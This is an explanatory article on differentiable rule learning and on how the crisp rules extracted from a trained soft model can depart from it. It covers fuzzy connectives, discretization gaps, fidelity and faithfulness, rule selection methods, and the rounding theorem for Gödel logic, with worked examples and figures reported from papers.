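# Turning soft learned logic into crisp rules, and how far the rules depart from the trained model

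## Soft rules, crisp rules and the ways they can disagree

Differentiable rule learning is a branch of machine learning that finds logical rules by gradient descent, the step-by-step numerical method that also trains neural networks. People want rules because they can read them, check them and run them with little computation. But gradient descent works on numbers that vary smoothly, while a rule in ordinary logic is either in the program or not. The usual solution is to give every candidate rule a continuous weight and every statement a truth value between 0 (false) and 1 (true), train that system, and then round the result into ordinary rules.

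The soft model is the trained system with its continuous weights, and the crisp rule set is the list of ordinary rules that a person reads. Discretization is any step that turns continuous weights into definite choices. In general, it is not guaranteed to preserve the model's answers.

### Rules and what they derive

A family tree is enough to show the parts of a rule. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *A Critical Review of Inductive Logic Programming Techniques for Explainable AI*, use two facts and one rule:

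- parent(i, a)
- parent(a, b)
- grandparent(X, Y) ← parent(X, Z), parent(Z, Y)

Read from right to left, the rule means that if X is a parent of Z and Z is a parent of Y, then X is a grandparent of Y. Lowercase letters stand for particular people, and capitals are variables. The part before the arrow is the head, and the part after it is the body. If X is i, Z is a and Y is b, both statements in the body are among the facts, so the rule derives the new fact grandparent(i, b).

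Datalog is a language of such rules, with names and variables but no functions. A Datalog rule fires if its body matches the data at least once, and further matches change nothing. For example, finding two routes from a grandparent to a grandchild gives the same conclusion as finding one. Rules can also use facts derived in earlier rounds. *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (Evans and Grefenstette, 2017) gives the example of a network with edges from a to b, b to c and c to a. Under one rule, X is connected to Y if an edge leads from X to Y. Under another, X is connected to Y if an edge leads from X to some Z that is connected to Y. After three rounds of applying both rules, every point is connected to every point, including itself. A fourth round adds nothing, so the process stops.

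Many systems that learn from tables of data use simpler rules, which have no variables and only test conditions on one case at a time, as in "if the first box is ticked and the second is not, then class 1".

### Why training needs soft rules

One established way to learn a program of this kind is to generate many candidate rules, give each an on/off flag, and search for a setting of the flags under which the switched-on rules derive all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. Gradient descent cannot do this search because it uses the error's response to very small changes in each parameter, and a flag can only be on or off.

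Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, met the same obstacle in networks whose nodes are logic gates such as AND and XOR. They let the values in the network lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and replace each gate's truth table with a formula. That alone leaves nothing to train, because the choice of gate at each node is still discrete. So they also give each node a probability for each of the 16 possible two-input gates, and the node outputs the average of all 16 results, weighted by those probabilities. Evans and Grefenstette do much the same with rules. Their system, ∂ILP, uses a pair of rules to define each predicate it learns. It assigns a probability to every candidate pair and, at each round of inference, combines the pairs' conclusions, weighted by those probabilities.

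The formulas that replace AND, OR and NOT are called fuzzy connectives. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) surveys many of them, and three families matter here. The last two columns show an example with a = 0.7 and b = 0.6.

| Family | a AND b | a OR b | NOT a | 0.7 AND 0.6 | 0.7 OR 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | a · b | a + b − a · b | 1 − a | 0.42 | 0.88 |
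| Gödel | min(a, b) | max(a, b) | 1 − a | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, a + b − 1) | min(1, a + b) | 1 − a | 0.3 | 1 |

In each family, OR follows from AND by De Morgan's law, so "a or b" means "not (not a and not b)". All three rows reproduce the ordinary truth tables when a and b are exactly 0 or 1, but they differ for values in between. If two statements are each more true than false, their conjunction can fall below one half in the product and Łukasiewicz rows but stays above it in the Gödel row. This difference matters a good deal when values are rounded.

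Designers have tended to choose connectives that train well. The product passes the error signal to both inputs, Gödel's minimum passes it only to the smaller one, and Łukasiewicz's formula passes it to neither when a + b is below 1. Evans and Grefenstette tried all three on 20 small logic problems and found that the product consistently did best. However, *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) points out that the product's gradients vanish as any one input approaches zero. How a connective behaves under rounding is a separate question from how well it trains.

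### One small model, trained and then rounded

Suppose a system has to learn when to water a houseplant from two readings, how dry the soil is and how far the leaves droop. It has a weight for each condition, w₁ for dry soil and w₂ for drooping leaves, and computes

water = (w₁ AND dry) OR (w₂ AND drooping).

With product connectives this becomes

water = 1 − (1 − w₁ · dry)(1 − w₂ · drooping).

Both weights start at 0.5. The first training example has dry soil (1), upright leaves (0) and the right answer "yes". The model outputs 0.5, for a squared error of 0.25. Raising w₁ would reduce the error, but changing w₂ would have no effect because the leaves are not drooping. The gradient for w₁ is −1, so a step of size 0.1 raises w₁ to 0.6. In the second example, the soil is wet but the leaves droop, and the right answer is "no". The same calculation lowers w₂ to 0.4. Training stops there, much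 too early, but both weights have already moved in the right direction.

Rounding the weights turns 0.6 into 1 and 0.4 into 0, which leaves the readable rule water ← dry. Applying this rule requires rounding the readings as well. The soft model's output counts as "yes" whenever it is above 0.5.

| Dry | Drooping | Soft output | Soft model | Crisp rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | no | no |
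| 0 | 1 | 0.40 | no | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0.60 | yes | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 | yes | yes |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.42 | no | yes |
| 0.45 | 1 | 0.56 | yes | no |

The rule and the model agree on the four rows with yes-or-no readings. The fifth row uses the numbers from a counterexample to product connectives in *Logic of Hypotheses* (Bizzaro and Daniele, 2025). The values 0.6 and 0.7 each round up to 1, but their product, 0.42, is below one half, so the rule's output is to water and the model's is not to. In the last row the outputs are reversed, because two weak pieces of evidence together put the soft model above the threshold, while rounding sets each of them to 0.

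Longer training would reduce the disagreement. At w₁ = 0.6, with upright leaves, the two disagree whenever the dryness reading is between 0.5 and about 0.83. At w₁ = 0.95 they disagree only between 0.5 and 0.53, and they stop disagreeing only when the weight reaches 1.

Researchers who build such systems often explicitly treat the soft model and the crisp rules as separate objects. *Transparent Classification with Multilayer Logical Perceptrons and Random Binarization* (2019) calls the continuous network a Multilayer Logical Perceptron (MLLP) and the discrete rules Concept Rule Sets (CRS). It introduces a training method meant to give the two "almost the same behavior", a phrase that can mean several things.

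### The discretization gap and its sign

The most common measure is the discretization gap, the difference in task score between the soft model and its crisp version. *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Gerlach, 2026) defines it for logic gate networks as the expected loss of the discretized network minus the expected loss of the trained soft one. A positive gap means that the crisp version is worse, and Gerlach notes that the gap can also be negative.

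In the houseplant example, suppose the right answer for each of the four yes-or-no readings is "yes" exactly when the soil is dry. The soft model gets all four right, but its outputs fall short of a full yes or no, so its mean squared error is about 0.094. The crisp rule also gets all four right, with an error of 0. The gap is therefore zero in accuracy but about −0.094 in squared error, because rounding removes the error that remained after training.

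Converting a real system to crisp rules can lower or raise its score. Bizzaro and Daniele trained MLLP on 12 standard classification datasets and scored it before and after conversion to CRS, using macro F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that weights rare and common classes equally. The score fell on six datasets, stayed the same to two decimals on five, and rose from 0.69 to 0.75 on one, a bank's marketing records. The largest fall was from 0.83 to 0.74, on a chess endgame dataset. These scores are averages over ten training runs. On the bank data, the soft model's score had a standard deviation of 0.08 between runs, so a few badly trained soft models may account for much of the gain. Across all 12 datasets, the mean score fell from 0.87 to 0.84.

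Not every definition of the gap keeps its sign. *Mind the Gap* (Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues, 2025) uses the absolute difference between the two accuracies. This is convenient for plotting how the gap closes during training, but the curve doesn't show whether the crisp network is more or less accurate than the soft one.

### Equal scores, different answers

A soft model and its crisp rule set can disagree on many inputs even when the accuracy gap between them is zero. Suppose each answers 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly. If they get the same 100 wrong, they agree on every question, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. If they share no errors, they disagree on the 200 questions that one of them gets wrong. With k shared errors, they disagree on 200 − 2k questions, which can be any even number from 0 to 200. If their errors were unrelated, they would share about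 10 and disagree on about 180.

Fidelity distinguishes these cases. It is the share of inputs on which the crisp rules and the soft model give the same answer, right or wrong. In the example it can be anywhere from 80% to 100% while the gap stays at zero. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023), a review of 89 papers, distinguishes fidelity, which compares the rules' predictions with the network's, from accuracy, which compares them with the true answers. A fidelity of 80% may not matter to someone who only wants a good set of rules, but someone using the rules to explain the soft model's decisions would, in one case out of five, be explaining a decision the model did not make.

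The two scores limit how often the models can disagree. The number of disagreements is at least the difference between their error counts and at most the sum. Yousefi and colleagues found that discretizing a standard logic gate network lowered its accuracy by about 3%, so at least three answers in a hundred must have changed, and possibly many more. The upper limit is lower for very accurate models. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Petersen and colleagues report a gap below 0.1% at an accuracy above 97.5%. The two models therefore cannot disagree on much more than 5% of the images, but that is still about fifty times the reported gap.

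Readers can often get only limits of this kind, because papers usually give task scores before and after conversion but seldom give fidelity. Outside differentiable logic, *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) finds that work on related methods for getting rules out of groups of decision trees also compares results on predictive performance and neglects fidelity of any form. *NN2Rules* (2022), which presents a method for turning a neural network into a list of rules, does report fidelity, in a separate table. An ordinary decision tree agreed with the network on 94.1% of cases in a dataset of adult incomes, but on only 82.0% in a dataset about contraception. The method's full rule list agreed with the network on 100% of cases in both datasets, so its accuracy had to equal the network's, although equal accuracy alone would not have shown that the two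 agreed.

### Agreement on every dataset

Fidelity is a percentage measured on a sample, so it can change with the sample. The houseplant rule has a fidelity of 100% on the first four rows of the table and 67% on all six. Logicians use a stricter pair of terms for claims that hold on any dataset. *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning* (Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik, 2022) introduced these terms to this field, and *Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models* (Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2024) defines them as follows. Let M(D) be the set of facts that the model predicts from a dataset D, and R(D) the set that the rules derive from it.

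- The rules are sound for the model if R(D) is contained in M(D) for every dataset D: whatever the rules derive, the model predicts too.
- The rules are complete for the model if M(D) is contained in R(D) for every dataset D: whatever the model predicts, the rules derive too.

Rules that are both sound and complete are faithful. Papers use these terms differently. El Mekkaoui and colleagues, for instance, use "completeness" for the share of inputs that at least one rule covers.

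Wang and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a model that suggests diagnoses. The data record that fever is a sign of both flu and tuberculosis, that Alice has a fever, and that she has been in contact with Bob, who has flu. The model predicts that Alice has flu. The rule "a patient has any disease that one of their symptoms indicates" is unsound because it derives both flu and tuberculosis, and the model did not predict tuberculosis. A rule set that derived neither disease would be incomplete because it would not explain the flu prediction. A rule that requires both a matching symptom and contact with someone who has the disease derives only flu. It matches the model exactly on this dataset, but to be faithful it would have to match the model on every other dataset too.

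Soundness and completeness are each easy to satisfy alone. An empty rule set derives nothing, so it is sound for every model, and a rule set that derives every possible fact is complete for every model, but neither is useful. Both properties compare the rules with the model, not with the truth, so rules that are faithful to a bad model reproduce its mistakes.

Whether the houseplant rule is faithful depends on what "every dataset" includes. If the sensors only report 0 or 1, there are four possible inputs, and the rule is faithful because it matches the model on all of them. If the sensors can also report values in between, the rule is unsound, because at (0.7, 0) it outputs "yes" and the model outputs "no". It is also incomplete, because at (0.45, 1) the model outputs "yes" and the rule outputs "no". A single counterexample refutes either property, however rare it is in practice, so a rule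 set can agree with its model on 99.9% of a test set and still be neither sound nor complete.

Faithful rules have perfect fidelity on any sample, and perfect fidelity on a sample means a gap of zero there in accuracy or F1, but neither implication holds in reverse. Wang and colleagues find that many papers in the field prove nothing and only say informally that the extracted rules "approximate" or "explain" the model, sometimes with supporting test results. Tena Cucala and colleagues had made the same complaint two years earlier, adding that researchers were judging the quality of the rules by inspecting them by hand. Inspection can show whether a rule is sensible, but a sensible rule can still misdescribe the model. For example, the rule water ← dry is sensible but wrong about what the half-trained model does at a dryness of 0.7.

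## How the crisp rules are selected: largest weight, threshold and pruning

The houseplant model had a separate weight for each condition, and each weight was rounded independently. In many rule learners, the softmax function instead turns the candidate rules' raw weights into positive weights that add up to 1, so one rule can gain weight only if others lose it. After training, someone has to decide which weights are large enough for their rules to be included in the program.

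Suppose a system is learning the relation parent(X, Y) and gives three candidate rules these weights:

- 0.48: parent(X, Y) ← father(X, Y)
- 0.45: parent(X, Y) ← mother(X, Y)
- 0.07: parent(X, Y) ← brother(X, Y)

The first two rules together are the right definition. Three common settings produce three different programs:

| Procedure | Rules kept | Who counts as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Argmax selection | father | fathers only |
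| Threshold of 0.5 | none | nobody |
| Threshold of 0.4 | father, mother | fathers and mothers |

Argmax selection keeps the largest weight and drops the rest. It assumes that exactly one option is right. It also ignores the margin, so weights of 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 give the same program as a weight near 1 on the first option. It returns a program even when the weights are untrained.

A fixed threshold keeps every rule whose weight is above a set number. The same threshold is probably not equally strict in every run, because softmax weights sum to 1 and shrink as the list of candidates grows. At most one weight can exceed 0.5, and at most nine can exceed 0.1. Fifty equally good rules would get 0.02 each, so a threshold of 0.5 or 0.1 would delete them all.

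The user can also tune the threshold by extracting a program at each of several values, scoring the programs on labelled data and keeping the best. If the data include fathers, mothers and brothers, any threshold from 0.07 to just below 0.45 gives the right definition. Tuning works if every good rule has a larger weight than every bad one and the data resemble the cases the rules will be applied to later.

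Pruning starts from a generous set of rules and tries deleting them one at a time, keeping each deletion if the score does not fall. Given all three rules, it removes the brother rule, which only causes mistakes. It keeps the father and mother rules if the data contain both fathers and mothers. If the data contain no mothers, it also removes the mother rule, because the score stays the same. The weights matter little here, except perhaps in deciding which rule to try first. That order can change the result, because when two rules cover the same cases, pruning can remove either one but not both.

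None of these procedures checks the rules against the soft model's answers. If the soft model applies its weighted rules once, it outputs 0.48 for a father, 0.45 for a mother and 0.07 for a brother. With a cut-off of 0.5, all three count as "no", so the program that matches the soft model has no rules.

A near-tie can occur even when training has worked. If half the positive examples are fathers and half are mothers, the usual logarithmic loss is lowest when each of the two rules has a weight of 0.5, because both rules are needed and their weights must sum to 1.

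### Differentiable inductive logic programming

Evans and Grefenstette avoid this tie in ∂ILP, where the competing candidates are pairs of rules. A template determines which clauses (single rules) the system can generate for each of the two places in a pair. In one worked example, the facts are p(a, b), p(b, c) and p(c, d), and the system has to learn a relation q that links any two points joined by a chain of p's. The first template generates 8 clauses and the second 58, which makes 464 pairs. Each pair (j, k) has a raw weight W[j, k], and softmax turns it into a share of the total:

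share of (j, k) = exp(W[j, k]) / sum of exp(W[j′, k′]) over all pairs.

The father and mother rules would form one such pair, and that pair could take all the weight.

The soft model then applies the rules in rounds, a procedure called forward chaining. One round, or step, goes as follows:

1. For each clause and each possible conclusion, the system multiplies the truth values of the two conditions in the body. If several matches support the conclusion, it takes the largest product.
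2. For each pair, it keeps the larger of the two clauses' values.
3. It averages the results of all the pairs, weighted by their shares.
4. It combines this average, b, with the value a that the conclusion already had, using the formula a + b − a · b.

The template fixes the number of steps in advance. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them 6,000 times to bring the final values closer to the labels.

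To extract a program, Evans and Grefenstette keep every clause whose probability is above 0.1, a threshold they call arbitrary. The threshold matters little when one pair of clauses has nearly all the weight. They check whether this is so using entropy, which is zero when one option has all the weight and largest when all options have equal weight. On tasks with error-free data they report zero entropy, except in runs that get stuck in a local minimum, a poor solution that no small change improves. At zero entropy, argmax and any ordinary threshold give the same program.

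Evans and Grefenstette trained the system 200 times on each of 20 small tasks, starting from different random weights each time. A run counted as a success if its mean squared error on new data was below 0.0001. Every run succeeded on 11 of the tasks. The success rate was 70% for learning "uncle", 14% for divisibility by five and 10% for divisibility by three. They do not consider the low rates a serious problem, because a user can train many times and keep the run with the lowest training loss. With a 10% success rate, 100 independent runs would include at least one success more than 99.99% of the time.

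However, these rates describe the soft model. For runs whose weights stay spread out, Evans and Grefenstette report the entropy and the soft model's error, but don't score the extracted program separately. Such runs appear mainly in their experiments with wrong labels. With 10% of the labels switched, the soft model's test error was zero to three decimals on four of six tasks, 0.005 on graph connectedness and 0.065 on learning "son". In their plots of entropy against the share of wrong labels, entropy falls again on some tasks as that share approaches 100%. If every label for "even number" is switched, the system learns a rule for odd numbers, with zero entropy. So concentrated weights show that the system has settled on a definite program, but that program may be wrong.

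### Runs that are right only in fuzzy logic

Step 4 of the procedure has a side effect. A rule fires again at every step, and each firing raises the value of its conclusion. If a candidate has weight w and its conditions are fully true, the conclusion's value after T steps is 1 − (1 − w)^T. Applied to the three parent rules, with each treated as a complete candidate definition, the formula gives:

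| Steps | Father (0.48) | Mother (0.45) | Brother (0.07) | Above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.07 | none |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.14 | father, mother |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.52 | all three |
| 25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | all three |

The same weights match the empty program, the right definition or a wrong one, depending on how long the inference runs, but they never match the program that argmax selects. The crisp rules don't depend on the length of inference in this way, because deriving the same fact twice changes nothing.

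With many steps, training strongly pushes the brother rule's weight towards zero but does little to favour either of the other two rules over the other, because a rule with a weight of only 0.17 still brings its conclusion to 0.99 after 25 steps.

Purgał, Cerna and Kaliszyk (2022), in *Differentiable Inductive Logic Programming in High-Dimensional Space*, measured how often this kind of disagreement occurs. They reran ∂ILP with general templates, where the original experiments had used templates fitted to each task. They trained for at most 2,000 steps, used 25 steps of inference and extracted programs by keeping the largest weights. Then they tested each run on new data twice, once in fuzzy logic and once as an ordinary program. Some of their results, as percentages of runs:

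| Task | Right in fuzzy logic | Right as a crisp program |
|---|---|---|
| Less than or equal | 100 | 100 |
| Member of a list | 100 | 84 |
| Even number | 94 | 70 |
| Node with two children | 100 | 61 |
| Node next to a red one | 90 | 46 |
| Connected nodes | 100 | 24 |
| Undirected edge | 100 | 19 |

Evans and Grefenstette reported 100% success on the last two tasks, using their own templates and the soft measure. The rerun's results on the soft measure match theirs, but at least three-quarters of the extracted programs are wrong.

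The undirected-edge task shows how this could happen. Two nodes count as joined if an edge runs between them in either direction, so the right program needs two clauses. Suppose one pair of clauses covers only the forward direction, another only the backward direction, and each has half the weight. After 25 steps the soft model's value is almost 1 in both directions, but argmax keeps only one pair and loses the other direction. A threshold of 0.1 would keep both pairs.

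Purgał and colleagues do not test this explanation, though results from their modified system are consistent with it. That system replaces a + b − a · b with the larger of a and b, so repeated firing no longer raises a value. On undirected edges, 94% of its runs were right in fuzzy logic and 94% were right as crisp programs. The evidence is weak because the system also differs in other ways and a gap remained on some tasks. For nodes with two children, 100% of runs were right in fuzzy logic and 74% were right as crisp programs.

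Purgał and colleagues add that solutions that work only in fuzzy logic usually generalize worse. Such a solution may give correct results with the number of inference steps used in training but fail on new inputs. Keeping the run with the lowest training loss does not exclude these solutions, because their loss is also low.

### Choosing several rules from one list

Weighing pairs takes a lot of memory, because 100 candidates for each of two clauses make 10,000 pairs. Evans and Grefenstette first tried a model that needed less memory, with a separate weight vector for each clause, but abandoned it because it got stuck in local minima on harder tasks.

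Shindo, Nishino and Yamamoto (2021), in *Differentiable Inductive Logic Programming for Structured Examples*, went back to weighing single clauses but gave each clause several weights. Shindo, Pfanschilling and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Differentiable Logic Programs for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, use the same idea in a system called NEUMANN. The user decides in advance how many rules, M, the program should have. The system then trains M weight vectors, each covering the whole list of candidates and each with its own softmax. A soft maximum joins the M weights of each clause into one:

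joint weight = γ · log(exp(w₁/γ) + … + exp(w_M/γ)).

For small γ, each clause's joint weight is close to the largest of its M weights, but the others still receive some of the error signal. In the paper's example, two vectors of weights for three clauses, (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), give joint weights of about (0.8, 0.7, 0.2). For 100 candidates and two rules, the system needs 200 weights instead of 10,000. In the parent example, one vector could settle on the father rule and the other on the mother rule, so both rules could approach a weight of 1.

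The rules selected depend on where argmax is applied. In the paper's example, applying it to the joint weights would keep only the first clause, but applying it to each vector separately keeps the first two. The vectors can also have their largest weights on the same clause, which leaves the program with one rule too few.

Shindo and colleagues selected the rules with argmax, which discarded little because the weights, they report, were sharply peaked after training. In one test, the system had to classify pictures of simple shapes by rules such as "two objects are close together", and a single clause ended up with a large weight. In another, it learned to delete items from lists and to sort them, which takes several clauses, and they report an accuracy of 1.0 on test data for each operation.

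Both systems also select clauses before they train these weights. The 2021 system scores each candidate by how many positive examples it helps derive, and refines only the best. NEUMANN samples candidates according to how strongly the gradient favours them. A good clause dropped at this stage is missing from both the soft model and the final rules, so its omission can make both worse without making them differ.

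### Choosing the conditions inside a rule

Selection can also work on parts of rules. Purgał and colleagues put a weight on each possible literal, a condition in a rule's body. With two clauses per predicate and two literals per clause, argmax then selects four literals per predicate. Weighting literals separately saves enough memory for the system to invent up to 150 helper predicates. It learned divisibility by five in 65% of runs when evaluated in fuzzy logic and in 61% when evaluated as a crisp program. With a weight on each pair of literals instead, the same task did not fit into 46 GB of graphics memory.

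The drawback is that uncertainty compounds across choices. If the four choices are independent and the winning literal has a weight of 0.6 in each, the definition argmax builds has only 0.6⁴, or about 13%, of the total weight. The other 87% belongs to definitions that differ from it in at least one literal.

Taking the argmax also produces a definition for every helper predicate, even those the target relation doesn't use. Purgał and colleagues remove the unused ones when they display learned programs for even numbers. Pruning by score is safe only on the data used to compute the score, but removing unused predicates is safe on any dataset, because a predicate that the target doesn't use, directly or indirectly, cannot affect what the program derives about the target.

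Some systems, DFOL among them, store a program as a matrix with one row per rule and one column per possible condition, and apply thresholds within the rows. Suppose the row for grandparent(X, Y) has these weights:

- 0.5 for parent(X, Z)
- 0.3 for parent(Z, Y)
- 0.2 for male(X)

A threshold of 0.25 keeps the first two conditions and gives the ordinary definition of a grandparent. A threshold of 0.1 keeps all three, so the rule finds only grandfathers. Raising the threshold on conditions therefore makes a rule more general, whereas raising the threshold on whole rules makes a program derive fewer conclusions, so the same error in setting a threshold can add conclusions in one system and remove them in another.

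### Rules decoded from vectors

Neural theorem provers do not start with a list of finished rules. The version by Rocktäschel and Riedel, which Evans and Grefenstette describe, starts from templates with placeholders, such as

#1(X, Z) ← #2(X, Y), #2(Y, Z).

Here #1 and #2 stand for predicates that the system has not yet found. Each symbol has a vector, a list of numbers that training adjusts. The prover works backwards from a goal, looks for rules and facts that could establish it, and gives each proof attempt a plausibility score between 0 and 1. Predicates can match approximately if their vectors are similar.

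A readable rule needs names, so decoding replaces each placeholder with the known predicate whose vector is nearest. This is argmax selection with similarity in place of weight, and it relies on the same assumption that one option is clearly right. The nearest predicate may still be far away. Suppose #1 decodes to "grandparent" and #2 ends up halfway between "father" and "mother". The prover can use both relations to find grandparents, including a mother's father. The decoded rule names only one of them, and if that is "father", the rule finds only a father's father.

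### Acceptance thresholds tuned on data

RuDaS (Cornelio and Thost, 2019) is a tool that generates artificial datasets from known rules, so that researchers can compare the rules a system learns with the true ones. Three of the systems Cornelio and Thost tested attach a confidence score to each rule: Neural-LP and the neural theorem prover, which are differentiable, and AMIE+, which searches for rules that hold often in the data. For each of these systems, they chose a threshold on the score by grid search over all their datasets, trying a range of values and keeping the best.

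They then applied the accepted rules to fresh facts and compared the results with what the true rules derive. Precision is the share of derived facts that are correct, and recall is the share of correct facts that the rules derive. The H-score divides the number of facts that both rule sets derive by the number that at least one of them derives. The averages over 120 datasets were:

| System | Threshold | Precision | Recall | H-score |
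|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE+ | 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| Neural-LP | 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Neural theorem prover | 0.0 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.07 |

A threshold of 0.0 accepts every rule. Apparently no higher threshold that Cornelio and Thost tried gave better results for the theorem prover. This suggests that the prover's confidence scores did little to separate good rules from bad ones, even though the researchers had given it all the templates it needed.

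Cornelio and Thost give no scores at other thresholds. These rules contain no negation, so removing one can never add a conclusion, and raising the threshold can only lower recall or leave it unchanged. The theorem prover's 0.39 is the highest recall that any threshold could have given its learned rules. A lower threshold might have raised Neural-LP's recall above 0.24, but its precision could have risen or fallen.

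The thresholds are also on different scales. Neural-LP's threshold of 0.6 applies to a renormalized probability, and rescaling can change which rules pass. Dividing the three parent weights by the largest gives 1, 0.94 and 0.15. A threshold of 0.6 then keeps the father and mother rules, whereas on the original weights it keeps none of the three.

The scores may be somewhat too high because the grid search covered the same datasets as the evaluation. They also measure how well the extracted rules match the true rules, not how well they match the soft model. A precision of 0.17 could mean that Neural-LP learned the wrong thing, or that it learned something better that was lost in extraction.

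## Rounding truth values: which soft connectives keep their meaning

A crisp rule set can disagree with the soft model even when the rules are selected perfectly. The houseplant rule did so at a dryness of 0.7 because of the product connective.

To get a yes-or-no answer from soft values, we can either evaluate the formula on them and round the result, or round the values first and then apply ordinary logic. Connectives keep their meaning under rounding if both methods give the same answer for every formula and every input.

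### The theorem for Gödel logic

Gödel logic uses the minimum for AND, the maximum for OR and 1 − x for NOT. Let ρ(x) be the rounded value of x, which is 1 if x is above 0.5 and 0 if x is below 0.5. Daniele and van Krieken (2025), in *Gradient-Based Optimization on Gödel Logic as Discrete Local Search*, prove a theorem that amounts to this:

If no variable has a value of exactly 0.5, rounding the Gödel value of a formula gives the same result as rounding every variable and evaluating the formula in ordinary logic.

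The proof checks each connective in turn.

- **NOT:** If x is above 0.5, then 1 − x is below it, and the other way round. So ρ(1 − x) = 1 − ρ(x).
- **AND:** The smaller of x and y is above 0.5 exactly when both are. So ρ(min(x, y)) = min(ρ(x), ρ(y)).
- **OR:** The larger of x and y is above 0.5 exactly when at least one of them is. So ρ(max(x, y)) = max(ρ(x), ρ(y)).

None of these operations can produce 0.5 from other values, because min and max return one of their inputs and 1 − x is 0.5 only when x is. The same argument therefore applies at every connective in a formula of any depth.

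The theorem excludes 0.5 because 1 − 0.5 is also 0.5, so a statement with that value and its negation (NOT) would round to the same value. NOT also requires the threshold to be one half. With a threshold of 0.6, for example, a statement with the value 0.5 and its negation would both count as false. Min and max alone would work with any threshold.

Daniele and van Krieken state the theorem on a different scale, where positive numbers mean true, negative numbers mean false, and NOT changes the sign. The sigmoid function converts their scale to the usual one, which runs from 0 to 1, and maps 0 to 0.5.

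With Gödel connectives, the houseplant model becomes

water = max(min(w₁, dry), min(w₂, drooping)).

With the weights still at 0.6 and 0.4, the Gödel model outputs 0.6 ("yes") at a dryness of 0.7 with upright leaves, and 0.45 ("no") at a dryness of 0.45 with fully drooping leaves. The rule water ← dry gives the same two answers, although it disagreed with the product model on both. By the theorem, the rule matches the Gödel model on every other input except readings of exactly 0.5, even though training stopped much too early.

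### How the other connectives fail

One pair of numbers is enough to show that a connective doesn't keep its meaning:

| Connective | Inputs | Soft result | Soft result, rounded | Inputs rounded first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product AND | 0.6, 0.7 | 0.42 | false | true |
| Product OR | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.64 | true | false |
| Łukasiewicz AND | 0.7, 0.7 | 0.4 | false | true |
| Łukasiewicz OR | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.6 | true | false |

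A single AND can only err towards false, because in both families its value never exceeds the smaller input. A single OR can only err towards true, and a formula that combines AND and OR can err in either direction.

The errors grow with the length of a rule under the product and Łukasiewicz connectives. If every condition has the value 0.9, a product rule with six conditions has the value 0.53, but one with seven has 0.48 and rounds to false. A Łukasiewicz rule has the value 0.5 with five conditions and 0.4 with six. A Gödel rule stays at 0.9 with any number of conditions. Under the product, repeating a condition can also change the answer, since 0.7 rounds to true but 0.7 AND 0.7 is 0.49, which rounds to false.

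Rounding keeps a rule's meaning if all the values are close enough to 0 or 1, but how close they have to be depends on the rule. With two equally true conditions, each must be above about 0.71 for their product to round to true. With ten, each must be above about 0.93.

### Why Gödel logic is hard to train

Gödel connectives round well, but many systems use the product because it trains better. Min and max each pass the error signal to only one input, so training adjusts only one variable in a whole Gödel formula. On a day with dry soil and fully drooping leaves, the Gödel houseplant model outputs its larger weight, w₁ = 0.6, and training adjusts only that weight. The product version would adjust both weights.

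Daniele and van Krieken show how training can get stuck as a result. Their example is the formula (A OR B) AND NOT B, which is true only if A is true and B is false. Suppose that A is −2 and B is 1 on their scale. The value of the formula is min(max(−2, 1), −1) = −1. This depends only on B, and lowering B would increase it, so training lowers B. Once B falls just below zero, say to −0.1, the value is min(max(−2, −0.1), 0.1) = −0.1. This still depends only on B, but raising B would now increase it, so training raises B. B keeps crossing zero, while A, the variable that needs to change, stays at −2.

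Their remedy, the Gödel Trick, adds fresh random noise to every variable at each training step. Sometimes the noise lifts A above B, and then A gets the update. They tested it on SAT problems, where the task is to find true-or-false values that make a given formula true. These are the results on a collection of random problems, with 100 runs per problem:

| Method | Runs that succeeded | Problems solved in at least one run |
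|---|---|---|
| Product logic | 2.9% | 6.6% |
| Gödel logic | 0.9% | 11.5% |
| Gödel logic with logistic noise | 25.0% | 57.5% |
| Gödel logic with uniform noise | 74.5% | 99.4% |

Łukasiewicz logic solved none of the easiest problems in a preliminary test. Without noise, Gödel logic failed on every problem in nine of the eleven benchmark groups, and neither kind of noise helped in one group. Satisfying a known formula differs from learning one from data, but both tasks involve many interdependent discrete choices.

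### Logic of Hypotheses

Bizzaro and Daniele use the theorem and the noise to learn rules. Their language, Logic of Hypotheses (LoH), extends propositional logic, which has AND, OR and NOT but no variables standing for objects. It adds a choice operator, a list in square brackets from which training selects one item. For example, [a, b] AND [c, d] AND NOT e stands for four formulas, one for each combination of choices. Including the constant "false" as an option allows a condition to be left out of an OR. The formula [dry, false] OR [drooping, false] therefore covers four watering rules: never water, water when the soil is dry, water when the leaves droop, and water when either happens.

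To train such a formula, the system gives each option Φᵢ a weight wᵢ and replaces the choice operator with ordinary connectives. There are two ways to do this:

- **Disjunctive:** (w₁ AND Φ₁) OR … OR (wₙ AND Φₙ)
- **Conjunctive:** (NOT w₁ OR Φ₁) AND … AND (NOT wₙ OR Φₙ)

If one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, both versions reduce to the chosen option. If two weights rounded to 1, the result would be a combination of two options, and if none did, it would be a constant. So exactly one weight has to be above 0.5. LoH ensures this in three steps, starting from a raw score for each option:

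1. During training, it adds random noise to each score.
2. It finds the mean of the two largest scores and subtracts it from all of them. Only the largest score is now positive.
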